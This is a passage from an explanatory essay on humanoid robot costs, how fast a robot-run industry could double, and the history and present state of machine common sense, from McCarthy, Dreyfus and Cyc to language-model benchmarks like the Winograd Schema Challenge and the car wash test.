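| Average selling price | 593,000 yuan | 167,000 yuan (about $25,000) | −72% |
| Average production cost | 73,200 yuan | 62,200 yuan (about $9,000) | −15% |

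Unitree's robots sold for eight times what they cost to make in 2023, and for less than three times in 2025. Most of the price cut therefore came out of Unitree's margin, which it can only reduce once. Still, $9,000 is a low cost for a machine with arms and legs, and ECNS lists a newer Unitree model from 26,900 yuan, or about $4,000. The body is already cheap compared with the half a million dollars it takes to raise an American, but the robots lack the skill to replace a worker, as the tests in unfamiliar buildings showed.

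Buyers mostly use humanoid robots for purposes other than manufacturing. El Diario Web reports that entertainment accounted for 33.6 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, data collection and research for another 27 per cent, and manufacturing for 12.8 per cent, or about 2,800 robots. In December, according to IT之家, Counterpoint still described their use in factories and warehouses as trials and expected clearer growth in 2027.

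Humanoids also depend on human labour far outside the plants that assemble them. A consultant quoted by ECNS says that more than half of the core components can come from suppliers to the electric car industry. That keeps robots cheap, but it means that robot makers rely on that industry's workers, as well as on miners, lorry drivers and chip engineers. The "not yet" version of the reproduction claim is therefore clearly true of robots. It is harder to defend the claim that the present way of making them will always need skilled people, because that depends on robots never learning to do those people's jobs.

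### How fast an industry could double

Suppose that robots did learn them. Machines could then multiply as fast as a complete set of mines, factories, power stations and robots could produce a second set. A simple formula shows what this *industrial doubling time* depends on. Let a be the value of what the machines produce in a year, divided by the value of the machines. Let s be the share of that output that goes into new machines, and d the share of machines that wear out each year. The stock then grows at the rate

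g = s × a − d,

and doubles in about ln 2 / g years.

In the world economy, very roughly, annual output is a third of the capital stock (a), a quarter of output is invested (s) and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year (d). Capital then grows at sa − d, or 3.3 per cent a year, and doubles in 21 years. If robots did all the work, day and night, and their owners put most of the output into more machines, the values might be a = 1, s = 0.8 and d = 0.1, and the doubling time would be one year. These values are illustrative, but they show that no single change is enough to make capital double that quickly. Raising a to 1 alone would give a doubling time of three and a half years.

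The main case for rapid doubling comes from *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 essay by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, which describes three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, who become much more productive. Next, robots replace the workers, and the robots and their factories copy themselves about once a year using roughly today's technology. Finally, machines that build with individual atoms cut the doubling time to weeks or days. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the same stages and the limits that natural resources might set.

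The one-year figure has some independent support. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* describes an estimate by the physicist Damon Binder, based on *input–output tables*, which are official statistics on how much each industry buys from every other, such as how much steel goes into making machinery and how much machinery goes into making steel. Binder asked how fast the whole system could expand if labour were free, and found that it would double roughly once a year, even with cautious assumptions and heavy regulation. Because the tables describe real industries, the estimate doesn't rely on an invented factory, as the lunar study does. But Binder assumed free labour, and if the reproduction claim is true, labour would not be free. The estimate therefore shows what would follow if the claim were false, and is not evidence against it.

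Critics of fast-growth forecasts usually point to the slowest step. Suppose each working factory turns out enough equipment for b new factories a year, but a new factory takes L years to build and start up. The growth rate g is then the solution of

g = b × e^(−gL).

With b = 1 and no delay, the doubling time is about eight months. A three-year delay, roughly what TSMC needed in Arizona, raises it to two years. With the same delay, if each factory produced ten times as much equipment, the doubling time would fall only to about ten months. Faster construction would matter more than higher output. Much of the delay at a chip fab comes from installing, testing and adjusting equipment. AI systems might shorten this work considerably, though nobody has shown by how much.

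Forethought also argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. This is plausible for iron, aluminium and silicon, which are abundant, though opening a new mine often takes more than a decade today. Waste heat is a firmer limit. People use about 20 trillion watts of power. If that power came from fuel and its use doubled every year, after six years it would exceed 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and the waste heat alone would warm the planet about as strongly as all human emissions do now. Annual doubling on Earth could therefore last for years, but not for many decades.

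The third stage is the most speculative. Its defenders point to living things. A reader of *The industrial explosion* noted that fruit flies can double their total mass in one to three days, and proposed growing robots from living tissue. But fruit flies grow that fast by eating food that other organisms have already made, much as von Neumann's self-replicating machine relied on a supply of ready-made parts. Plants start from air, water, minerals and sunlight, and mostly grow more slowly, although some algae double within a day. Biology shows that fast replication from simple materials is physically possible, but not that anything replicating that fast can make a chip or a steel beam.

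The estimates can be set beside the growth rates people have measured.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 37 years | Fastest on record |
| The Hutterites | 16 years | Record from 1880 to 1950 |
| Industrial robots in use | about 8 years | 9% growth in 2025 |
| The lunar factory | 1 year | Trial assumption |
| An economy run by robots | about 1 year | Estimate that assumes free labour |
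| AI computing capacity | about 7 to 9 months | Growth in recent years |

The last row combines Epoch AI's estimate of total capacity, which has doubled about every seven months since 2022, with the 2.5-fold yearly growth in hardware that MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. On either figure, AI hardware is already growing much faster than the human population ever has. This growth has come mainly from chips that do more calculations with each generation, and from AI companies buying a growing share of the chips and memory that existing fabs can make. New fabs have contributed less, and machines copying themselves have contributed nothing. Once AI companies buy most of the fabs' output, AI hardware can grow only as fast as new fabs and better chips allow.

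How soon robots could outnumber people also depends on how many there are at the start. If the roughly 50,000 humanoids expected in 2026 doubled every year, they would outnumber today's 8 billion people after a little over 17 years, about as long as it takes to raise a child. At the 9 per cent annual growth rate of industrial robots, it would take about 139 years.

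## Common sense: why it resisted programming

The claim that nobody can program common sense dates from a time when many AI researchers were trying to do so. From the late 1950s to the 1980s, they wrote everyday knowledge as statements in a logical language so that a computer could draw conclusions from them. Their failure is the best evidence for the claim, but it matters why they failed.

### McCarthy's advice taker

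In a talk in November 1958, John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave AI its name, proposed the advice taker, a program that people would improve by telling it facts instead of rewriting it (*Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy, 1960). By his definition, a program has common sense if it works out for itself enough of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows.

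In his example, a man sitting at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. In plain words, the program has statements like these:

- The man is at his desk, the desk and the car are at his home, and his home and the airport are in the same county.
- If one thing is at a second, and the second is at a third, then the first is at the third.
- Anyone can walk between two places at home.
- Anyone who is at the car can drive it between two places in the county.

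The program deduces that the man can walk to the car and then drive to the airport, so it outputs an instruction to start walking. Only the statements of his position and his goal are specific to this trip. The others are general and cover every possible drive between n places, which would otherwise need a list of n(n − 1)/2 entries, or 4,950 for 100 places.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said in the discussion after the talk that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected that a taxi might be cheaper, and that the right answer also depended on the time of the flight, the speed of the car and thousands of other things. He mainly asked how a program with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few it needed. He didn't believe any program could sort all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones for any given problem.

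McCarthy replied that he had chosen a simple case to study the reasoning. He thought the case already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them would make it easy to add complexity. He was right about the difficulties, but adding complexity never became easy.

### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) made a similar objection to translation by computer. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A translator has to know whether "pen" means a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen but small enough to fit in a playpen.

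Neither grammar nor the neighbouring words supply this knowledge. A program could follow a rule that "pen" means the writing tool whenever "inkstand" appears nearby. The rule works for "The pen was in the inkstand" but gives the wrong answer for "The inkstand was in the pen".

When colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. This argument isn't strong on its own, because a program can store the number eight and deduce the rest by arithmetic. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might do so, but made the better point that nobody had a serious proposal for making it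 draw such inferences when a person would.

His conclusion also varied in strength. He wrote that high-quality automatic translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future, which left open that it might come later, but also that no "existing or imaginable program" could settle the meaning of "pen" in his story. Bar-Hillel (1962) added that unaided machine translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators. He was imagining programs whose knowledge somebody had to enter by hand, and he had no argument against programs that learn it from text. Such programs now usually translate his sentence correctly.

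### The frame problem

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty that arises even when a program has very few facts. They were trying to prove that someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get through. The proof failed until they added a statement that the person still has the telephone after looking up the number. The difficulty of describing what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone became known as the *frame problem*.

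The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the problem with two rules. Painting an object a certain colour gives it that colour, and moving an object to a place puts it there. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anybody would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. But the rules only imply that the object is in the garden, because they leave open the possibility that moving it changed its colour. The programmer has to add that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position. These additions are called *frame axioms*.

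The number of frame axioms grows quickly. Suppose a household robot has 20 possible actions, and its programmer describes the house by 50 facts that can change, such as whether the kettle is full. Most actions leave most facts alone, so the programmer may need up to

20 × 50 = 1,000

statements about what does not change. The worst case is twice that in Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, which counts separate statements for true facts that stay true and false facts that stay false.

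An obvious remedy is a default rule that nothing changes without a reason. A default has to give way when an exception turns up, but in ordinary logic a new statement can never cancel an earlier conclusion. Researchers devised logics that allow exceptions, and these had problems too. In the Yale shooting problem, a well-known example from 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person. A program that assumes as few changes as possible can conclude that the person dies, or equally that the gun unloaded itself during the wait and the person survived, because each version contains one exception to the default.

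Raymond Reiter, of the University of Toronto, published a neater solution in 1991 that uses ordinary logic. The programmer takes one fact at a time and lists everything that can change it. For a fact F, the resulting *successor state axiom* is

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)).

Here s is the situation before an action a, and do(a, s) is the situation after it. γ⁺ covers the cases in which the action makes F true, and γ⁻ those in which it makes F false. The symbols ↔, ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "if and only if", "or", "and" and "not". For example, an object is blue after an action if and only if the action painted it blue, or it was already blue and the action did not paint it another colour. The axiom does not mention moving the object or opening a door, so these actions do not change its colour. The robot's programmer now needs 70 axioms, 50 of this kind and 20 that state when each action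 is possible.

A program can also use the axioms to work backwards, turning a question about the future into one about the present. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, give the example of a switch that someone flips twice. By the axiom for the switch, it is up after the second flip exactly if it was down after the first, and it was down after the first exactly if it was up at the start.

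### Deciding what is relevant

Reiter's method works only if the programmer has thought of everything that can change each fact. If someone moves the object into a pot of paint, its colour changes and the axiom is wrong. Soutchanski therefore says that the method solves the frame problem "sometimes", for simple actions that happen one at a time and have definite results. McCarthy and Hayes had met a similar difficulty with the telephone call. They listed seven reasons it could fail, including that the page was missing from the directory, that someone had inked out the number, and that the person at the other end suddenly fell ill. They noted that they could think of as many more as they wished.

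The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the narrow problem as "more-or-less solved". The wider problem is how a machine with a vast store of knowledge finds the part that matters. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it doesn't need to reconsider the date or the temperature, but it does need to recognise that a spoon in the cup has moved too. Other facts matter only for certain tasks, such as that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that part of the shelf is clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could write rules about which facts matter in which context, but the robot would then need rules for recognising the context, a problem Dreyfus called a "regress of contexts".

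The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can set a limit in advance on what might be relevant, so restricting the robot to part of its knowledge can't solve the problem. Fast searching doesn't solve it either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has decided to search for them. Drew McDermott, one of the two researchers behind the shooting example, pointed out that people overlook consequences too. A machine therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but it still has to judge relevance correctly most of the time.

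Some philosophers, such as Lormand (1998) in *Frame Problem*, consider the wider philosophical versions of the problem only superficially related to the narrow one they are named after. Even if they are right, a machine that cannot tell what matters will be of little use outside the situations its programmers foresaw.

### Dreyfus on skill and background

Dreyfus, who taught at MIT and then at Berkeley, thought the mistake was to treat common sense as a body of facts in the first place. He made the case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and in a later edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. The argument can be set out like this:

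1. People deal with everyday situations mostly by skill, without consulting facts or rules.
2. A fact or rule is useful only to someone who can tell when it applies, and a further rule about when to apply it raises the same difficulty again.
3. People escape this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing already make some things stand out as important.
4. This background consists of abilities and habits, not of more facts.
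5. Therefore no list of facts and rules, however long, can supply common sense.

He supported the claim about skill with *Mind over Machine* (1986), a study of how people become experts that he wrote with his brother Stuart. A learner driver may change gear at a speed set by the instructor, while an experienced driver changes gear by feel and may drive worse if she thinks about it. The brothers also asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. Conscious calculation can hardly explain that, but the test involved only one player, and his brain may have been following rules he was unaware of.

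Dreyfus used the example of a chair to explain the background. A program might store the fact that chairs have legs, a seat and a back, but some chairs lack legs, and no list of parts explains what a chair is for. A chair's purpose depends on how human bodies bend and tire, and on customs such as eating and writing at tables. Dreyfus noted that if our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, ordinary chairs would be useless for sitting. People don't have to learn this as a fact, because they have human bodies.

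Part of the background is social. People sense how far to stand from someone they are talking to, and they adjust the distance for a friend, a stranger or a noisy room. They learn this as children from others who step back or lean in, and few could state a rule for it.

### Polanyi on what people cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognise one face among a thousand but usually cannot say how. The police can help a witness build a likeness from pictures of noses and chins, but the witness still cannot explain how she matches the pictures to the face she remembers.

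His example of the bicycle, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is more precise. A rider who starts to tip over steers into a curve on the side towards which the bicycle is falling. To balance at a lean of angle θ, the curve needs a radius of roughly

r = v² / (g tan θ),

where v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and teaching it to beginners will not keep them upright.

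The bicycle also shows the limits of Polanyi's point. Riders cannot state the rule for balancing, but one exists, and engineers have used the same physics to build robots that ride bicycles. Turing had already distinguished rules that people consciously follow from laws that describe what they do. Dreyfus could answer that balance depends on a few measurable quantities, while almost anything might affect how close to stand to a colleague. That difference makes his fourth step plausible for social life but doesn't prove it. The obvious way to test that step was to write down as much common sense as possible and see whether the result worked.

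### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, who had taught computer science at Stanford, began that test in 1984 at MCC, an industrial research consortium in Texas. His earlier programs had produced some promising discoveries and then stopped producing new ones, which he blamed on their lack of common sense. His new project, Cyc, was to contain the common knowledge that nobody bothers to print. Once it had enough of this knowledge, he expected it to read and learn the rest by itself.

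The staff wrote, for example, that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Cyc also included the fact that an apple is not bigger than a person. Bar-Hillel's sentence requires this kind of fact about size.

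The staff translated each statement into a formal language based on logic, and the program combined the statements to reach new conclusions. The staff also sorted the statements into contexts, so that the program could treat vampires as real in a novel but not in a medical database. This kept contradictory statements apart and narrowed the search for relevant facts, but people had to design the contexts.

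In 1986 Lenat estimated that programming common sense would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. Cyc had about a million assertions in 1994 and more than 24 million in 2017. By the time Lenat died in 2023, he and his colleagues had spent more than 2,000 person-years and written more than 25 million rules, according to Dignity Memorial's *Douglas Lenat*. They had averaged about one rule every ten minutes of work. The total cost was about $200 million by one estimate, or roughly $8 a rule. The staff had written about 100 times as many rules as Lenat's lower estimate, but Cyc still could not learn most things without their help.

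Cyc did work for some tasks. In 1994 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt saw a demonstration in which a request for a picture of "someone relaxing" produced a photograph of three men in beachwear with surfboards. Cyc had connected the request to a written description of the picture. But when Pratt tried everyday questions of his own, he found large gaps. Later customers included the bank Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, where Cyc helped medical researchers search patient records with questions in ordinary English. These were useful jobs in restricted areas, where specialists could add the missing knowledge.

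Later judgements differ more in tone than in substance. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* calls the results "rather unimpressive" for the resources spent. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, admires Cyc as a "magnificent experiment" but thinks it showed the need for frameworks beyond logic. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, doesn't expect Cyc to replace language models, but thinks somebody still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it, as Lenat tried to do.

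Lenat never called the project a failure. In 2016 he and his colleagues said Cyc was finally ready for general use. In his last paper, written with Marcus in 2023, he argued that language models are fluent and broad in coverage but unreliable, while Cyc can show each step of its reasoning. He concluded that developers should combine the two. This was a considerable change from the original plan, which relied on hand-written knowledge for breadth as well.

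Cyc does not prove that the task was impossible, because nobody knows how many rules common sense would take. A supporter can always say that 25 million were too few. Lenat knew from the start that the work might take decades or even centuries, according to *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary posted by PlanetKR. But a method that needs a hundred times as many rules as planned, and has no foreseeable end, is a poor way to build common sense even if it would eventually work.

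### Does the argument apply to learning from data?

Most of this evidence concerns one method, which is to give a program explicit facts. McCarthy held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it, and Cyc rested on the same idea. Training a neural network does not rest on that idea, and the network's weights are not a list of facts that it looks up. The five steps of Dreyfus's argument therefore do not rule out a trained network with common sense. Someone who accepts all five might conclude that training is the right approach, because it can produce a skill that no one can put into words.

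Dreyfus partly agreed. In a 1988 essay, "Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain", he and his brother welcomed the revival of neural networks, which could learn without anyone first producing a theory of the subject. But they doubted that a network would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many rules, as in the coloured-grid puzzles, and a network may learn one that no person would consider. Dreyfus liked to tell the story of an army network that seemed to learn to pick out photographs of tanks in a forest. It had actually learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a different day from those without. The story is probably a legend, but networks do make mistakes of this kind.

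The brothers concluded that a network might need a brain-like structure, human needs and emotions, and a humanlike body before it would generalise as humans do. This adds a sixth step to the argument, that only a being with a body and a life like ours can acquire the background. If so, the argument also counts against models trained on text alone.

Dreyfus applied the same standard to other approaches. He thought that Brooks's early robots, which reacted directly to their surroundings without a stored description of them, avoided the frame problem instead of solving it, because they responded only to fixed features and not to changes in what mattered. He preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain, in which past experience shapes a set of stable patterns of activity, called attractors, and a new situation moves the brain into one of them. The brain needs no stored fact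 to represent what the situation means. Dreyfus wrote in 2008 that a machine with human common sense would also need a model of our culture and of a body very like ours, with its desires, pains and ways of moving.

Lenat had disputed the need for a body, citing Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind from birth and could not use her hands. She had learned mostly from books that other people read to her, yet she had plenty of common sense. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body with a front and a back, that other people moved her around in the world, and that she shared their feelings and needs. That is fair, but her case suggests that a person can acquire a great deal of common sense through language, with much less physical experience than most people have. The writers of the books had bodies too, and what they chose to mention reflects what matters to people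 with bodies. A network trained on enough such writing might pick up much of the background second-hand.

Even the sixth step would not create a permanent barrier. Dreyfus left open the possibility that an artificial being could have common sense if it had a suitable body and upbringing, and he did not claim that living tissue was necessary. He died in 2017, shortly before large language models became the first serious test of his doubts about learning without a body.

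## Common sense: what systems trained on data have learned

Cyc's staff had to think of each everyday fact before their program could use it. Today's language models can answer most questions about toy boxes, spilled milk and awkward dinner guests without anyone doing this for them. They acquired this ability by learning to predict text, and researchers disagree about whether it is common sense or a good imitation.

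### How predicting words can teach facts

For most of its training, a language model guesses the next word in texts that people wrote. Suppose one text contains "The shoes don't fit in the box because the box is too small." To guess the last word, the model gives every possible word a probability. Its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to "small", so the error falls from about 0.69 to about 0.11 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the sentence had continued "because the shoes are too" instead, the next word would probably have been "big".

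Training text contains a huge number of sentences about fitting cars into garages, sofas through doorways, or feet into shoes. In all of them, the object has to be smaller than the space. A change to the weights that captures this pattern lowers the error on all these sentences at once, so training favours it.

Researchers can test a language model for common sense with a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small." "It" refers to the suitcase, but changing "small" to "large" makes "it" refer to the trophy. Researchers can replace "it" with each noun in turn and check which version the model assigns a higher probability. Correct answers are ambiguous evidence, because the model may have learned something general about size or may only have been trained on many similar sentences.

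### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The trophy sentence comes from a test that Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed in 2010 as a better measure of understanding than Turing's conversation test. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair of sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) covers the test's history.

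Each *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes the noun a pronoun refers to. Both sentences have to sound so natural that a reader hardly notices the ambiguity. Word associations must not give the answer away, so the rules exclude "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Testers pick one sentence from each pair at random, so a program that always chooses the nearest noun does no better than guessing, which gets 50 per cent right. People get about 95 per cent right.

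In the only contest, held in 2016, six programs answered 60 pronoun questions, and the best got 58 per cent right. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. The first program to beat chance on the original collection of schemas did so in 2018, with 57.1 per cent, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Models that had already learned from large amounts of text scored much higher. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5 per cent with one in May 2019, and by November another group had reached 90.1 per cent.

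Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, wrote the 2022 history with Gary Marcus and other colleagues. They concluded that the programs had beaten the test without showing common sense. The designers had assumed that a program would need everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun means, because people use it to do so, and they now call that assumption a mistake. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques and no understanding.

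### Clues in the wording and leaked questions

The schemas were meant to rule out solving by word association, but researchers found that 37 of the 273 most widely used sentences were easy to solve that way. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees, so a program can choose the roof from that pattern alone.

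The designers had also published the schemas on the web, where later models could pick them up during training. Many high-scoring systems had extra training on similar pronoun questions. Testers also usually marked each sentence separately, so a program that always picked the same noun would get half the sentences right without ever getting both sentences in a pair right. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues corrected for these flaws in 2021, scores fell significantly. Kocijan and colleagues note, however, that this analysis covers models trained specifically on labelled questions, not the more recent successes of models without such training.

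*WinoGrande* (2019), by Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, tried to remove the clues automatically. Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, and a filter then discarded the easy ones. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes how the filter works:

1. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers.
2. Many simple programs, each trained on a random part of the collection, try to predict the answers from those numbers.
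3. If more than 75 per cent of the programs get a sentence right, it probably contains a statistical clue, and it becomes a candidate for removal.
4. The filter removes the easiest candidates and starts again.

Filtering left 12,282 sentences. People got 94 per cent right and the best early model got 79.1 per cent, while GPT-4 later reached 87.5 per cent, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). The filter can find only the clues that its own language model picks up, and Kocijan and colleagues consider many of the sentences flawed. *WinoWhat* reworded the 1,267 sentences usually used for testing, and every model did worse on the new wording. Memorisation seemed to explain little of the drop, so the models probably relied on details of phrasing even in sentences they had never seen.

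### Questions with a catch

SimpleBench, a more recent test, has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. In the best-known example, someone drops ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes, and the question is how many whole cubes are left at the end. The realistic answer is none, because the ice melts, but the numbers in the question can lead a test-taker to do arithmetic instead. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each question has six options, so guessing scores about 17 per cent, and the testers run each model five times.

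The scores in the table have risen quickly. Those up to November 2025 come from SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, and the last two come from the software company Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), which copies the ranking as of 8 September 2026.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
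| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 83.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

People scored 83.7 per cent, so the best model may now be ahead. But Tabbit marks its figures as unverified, and the introduction on SimpleBench's own site still lists an earlier model, Claude Fable, as the leader with 81.9 per cent. The human figure is also rough, because it comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way. The newest models are therefore about level with the people tested, who no longer have a clear lead on SimpleBench.

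Google has since released Humanity's First Exam, a test of consistency with 544 elementary questions in text and pictures, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model has to get a question and slight variations of it right every time. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google reports significant progress over the previous six months.

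### Walk or drive to the car wash?

In early 2026 a Mastodon user named Kevin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to the car wash 50 metres away. All four told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The car has to be at the car wash, so he should drive.

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model the question ten times. Only five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right every time, and 33 were never right. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. One of Perplexity's models chose to drive, but only because it calculated that producing the food to fuel a walk would pollute more than driving.

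Wunderlich's company sells access to AI models and has an interest in showing that the models need its tools, but it also addressed an obvious objection by asking 10,000 people the same question. Only 71.5 per cent of them chose to drive, though they were answering a quick survey in a mobile app and had nothing to gain from being right. Wunderlich compares them with GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, but the two figures measure different things. Each person answered only once, and perhaps the same seven in ten would say "drive" every time, whereas GPT-5 changed its answer when asked the same question again.

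*The Model Says Walk* (2026) used variations on the question to find out what the models were responding to. For each version, the researchers calculated a score,

s = ln (probability of "walk" / probability of "drive"),

which is above zero when the model favours walking. A score of 2.2, for instance, means odds of about nine to one. They then varied the distance, and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For the car wash, distance shouldn't matter, so a graph of s against distance should be flat and below zero.

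None of the seven models produced a flat graph. The score fell with distance much as it did for coffee, and the car wash only shifted the whole curve towards driving, by 2.0 to 10.1. The models therefore treated the purpose of the trip as one factor among several, when it should have decided the answer.

The result also depends heavily on how the tester asks. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that did well in this study, preferred driving on all six wordings of the car wash question, but had been right in only one of ten attempts in Wunderlich's test. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 attempts when told to set out the situation and the task before answering. When the same instruction was inside a long commercial prompt, the model was right in none of 20 attempts with one version and 6 of 20 with another.

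In a later poll by Wunderlich's company, 36 of 49 models still answered "walk", according to Opper's *I want to wash my car*. Claude Opus 4.8 has answered correctly, though only in a single recorded attempt. The question is now too famous to be a good test. In another poll, a model that answered correctly cited articles about the car wash test to support its answer.

### Knowledge that models have but don't use

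In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 new questions of the same kind. Each asks for help with a plan that cannot work and includes numbers that suggest a calculation. The plans include carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and paying with a photograph of banknotes.

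The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and declined to go along with the plan 54.8 per cent of the time. Eight of the models did so less than 30 per cent of the time, and they did worse when a question included extra numbers. Wu and colleagues kept the questions that a strong model had got wrong during development, so models fail less often in ordinary use than these figures suggest.

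They also went back to questions on which a model had identified the problem but helped anyway, and asked about the relevant fact on its own. The models usually answered correctly. Changing the instructions, with no further training, closed much of the gap. These models had most of the everyday knowledge they needed but often failed to apply it, whereas Cyc's developers had expected the knowledge itself to be the bottleneck.

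People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, most people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

### Physics and social life on video

Sentences about everyday life leave out much of what people know from looking. Psychologists test this knowledge in babies by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen. Babies look longer at these events, which suggests that they expected something else. Researchers use the same idea on models that learn by predicting video. At each moment t they calculate

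surprise = ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖,

the distance between the model's prediction ẑₜ and a numerical summary zₜ of what the video actually shows. Given two matching clips, one possible and one impossible, the model passes if the impossible clip surprises it more.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) found that a model trained only to predict ordinary videos got about 98 per cent of the pairs right on IntPhys, an early test. Even a model trained on a week of video did better than chance. The models were not given the rule that solid objects continue to exist when hidden.

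The results were much worse on *IntPhys 2* (2025), which has about 1,400 clips of more realistic virtual scenes with shadows and moving cameras. The clips test whether a model expects objects to persist when out of sight, keep their properties, move along continuous paths, and block one another. Most models scored around 50 per cent, no better than chance, while people were nearly perfect. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports that training a model on video from cameras worn by small children did not significantly improve its score. The footage was a tiny fraction of what the large models learn from, so either the amount or the kind of data could explain this result.

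Video tests can contain clues too. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes a remedy similar to the original Winograd pairs. Testers ask the same question about two nearly identical clips that have opposite answers, and the model gets credit only if it gets both right. Human scores need checking as well. In the original *IntPhys* (2018), people did little better than chance on one set of clips in which the objects stayed visible, apparently because they couldn't attend to all the objects at once.

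Newer models still do far worse than people at interpreting scenes. In October 2026 the data company Scale and the start-up Elorian released Humanity's Sixth Sense, a set of 522 questions about 288 pictures and 234 video clips. Examples include whether a car will fit between two parked ones and who in a room has unspoken authority. People got 93.1 per cent right. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6 per cent, and the median was 30.9 per cent, according to iXBT's *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). Scale attributed 94 per cent of the errors to details the models had missed in the image and 5 per cent to faulty reasoning. Letting the models reason for longer did not help.

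### Running a shop

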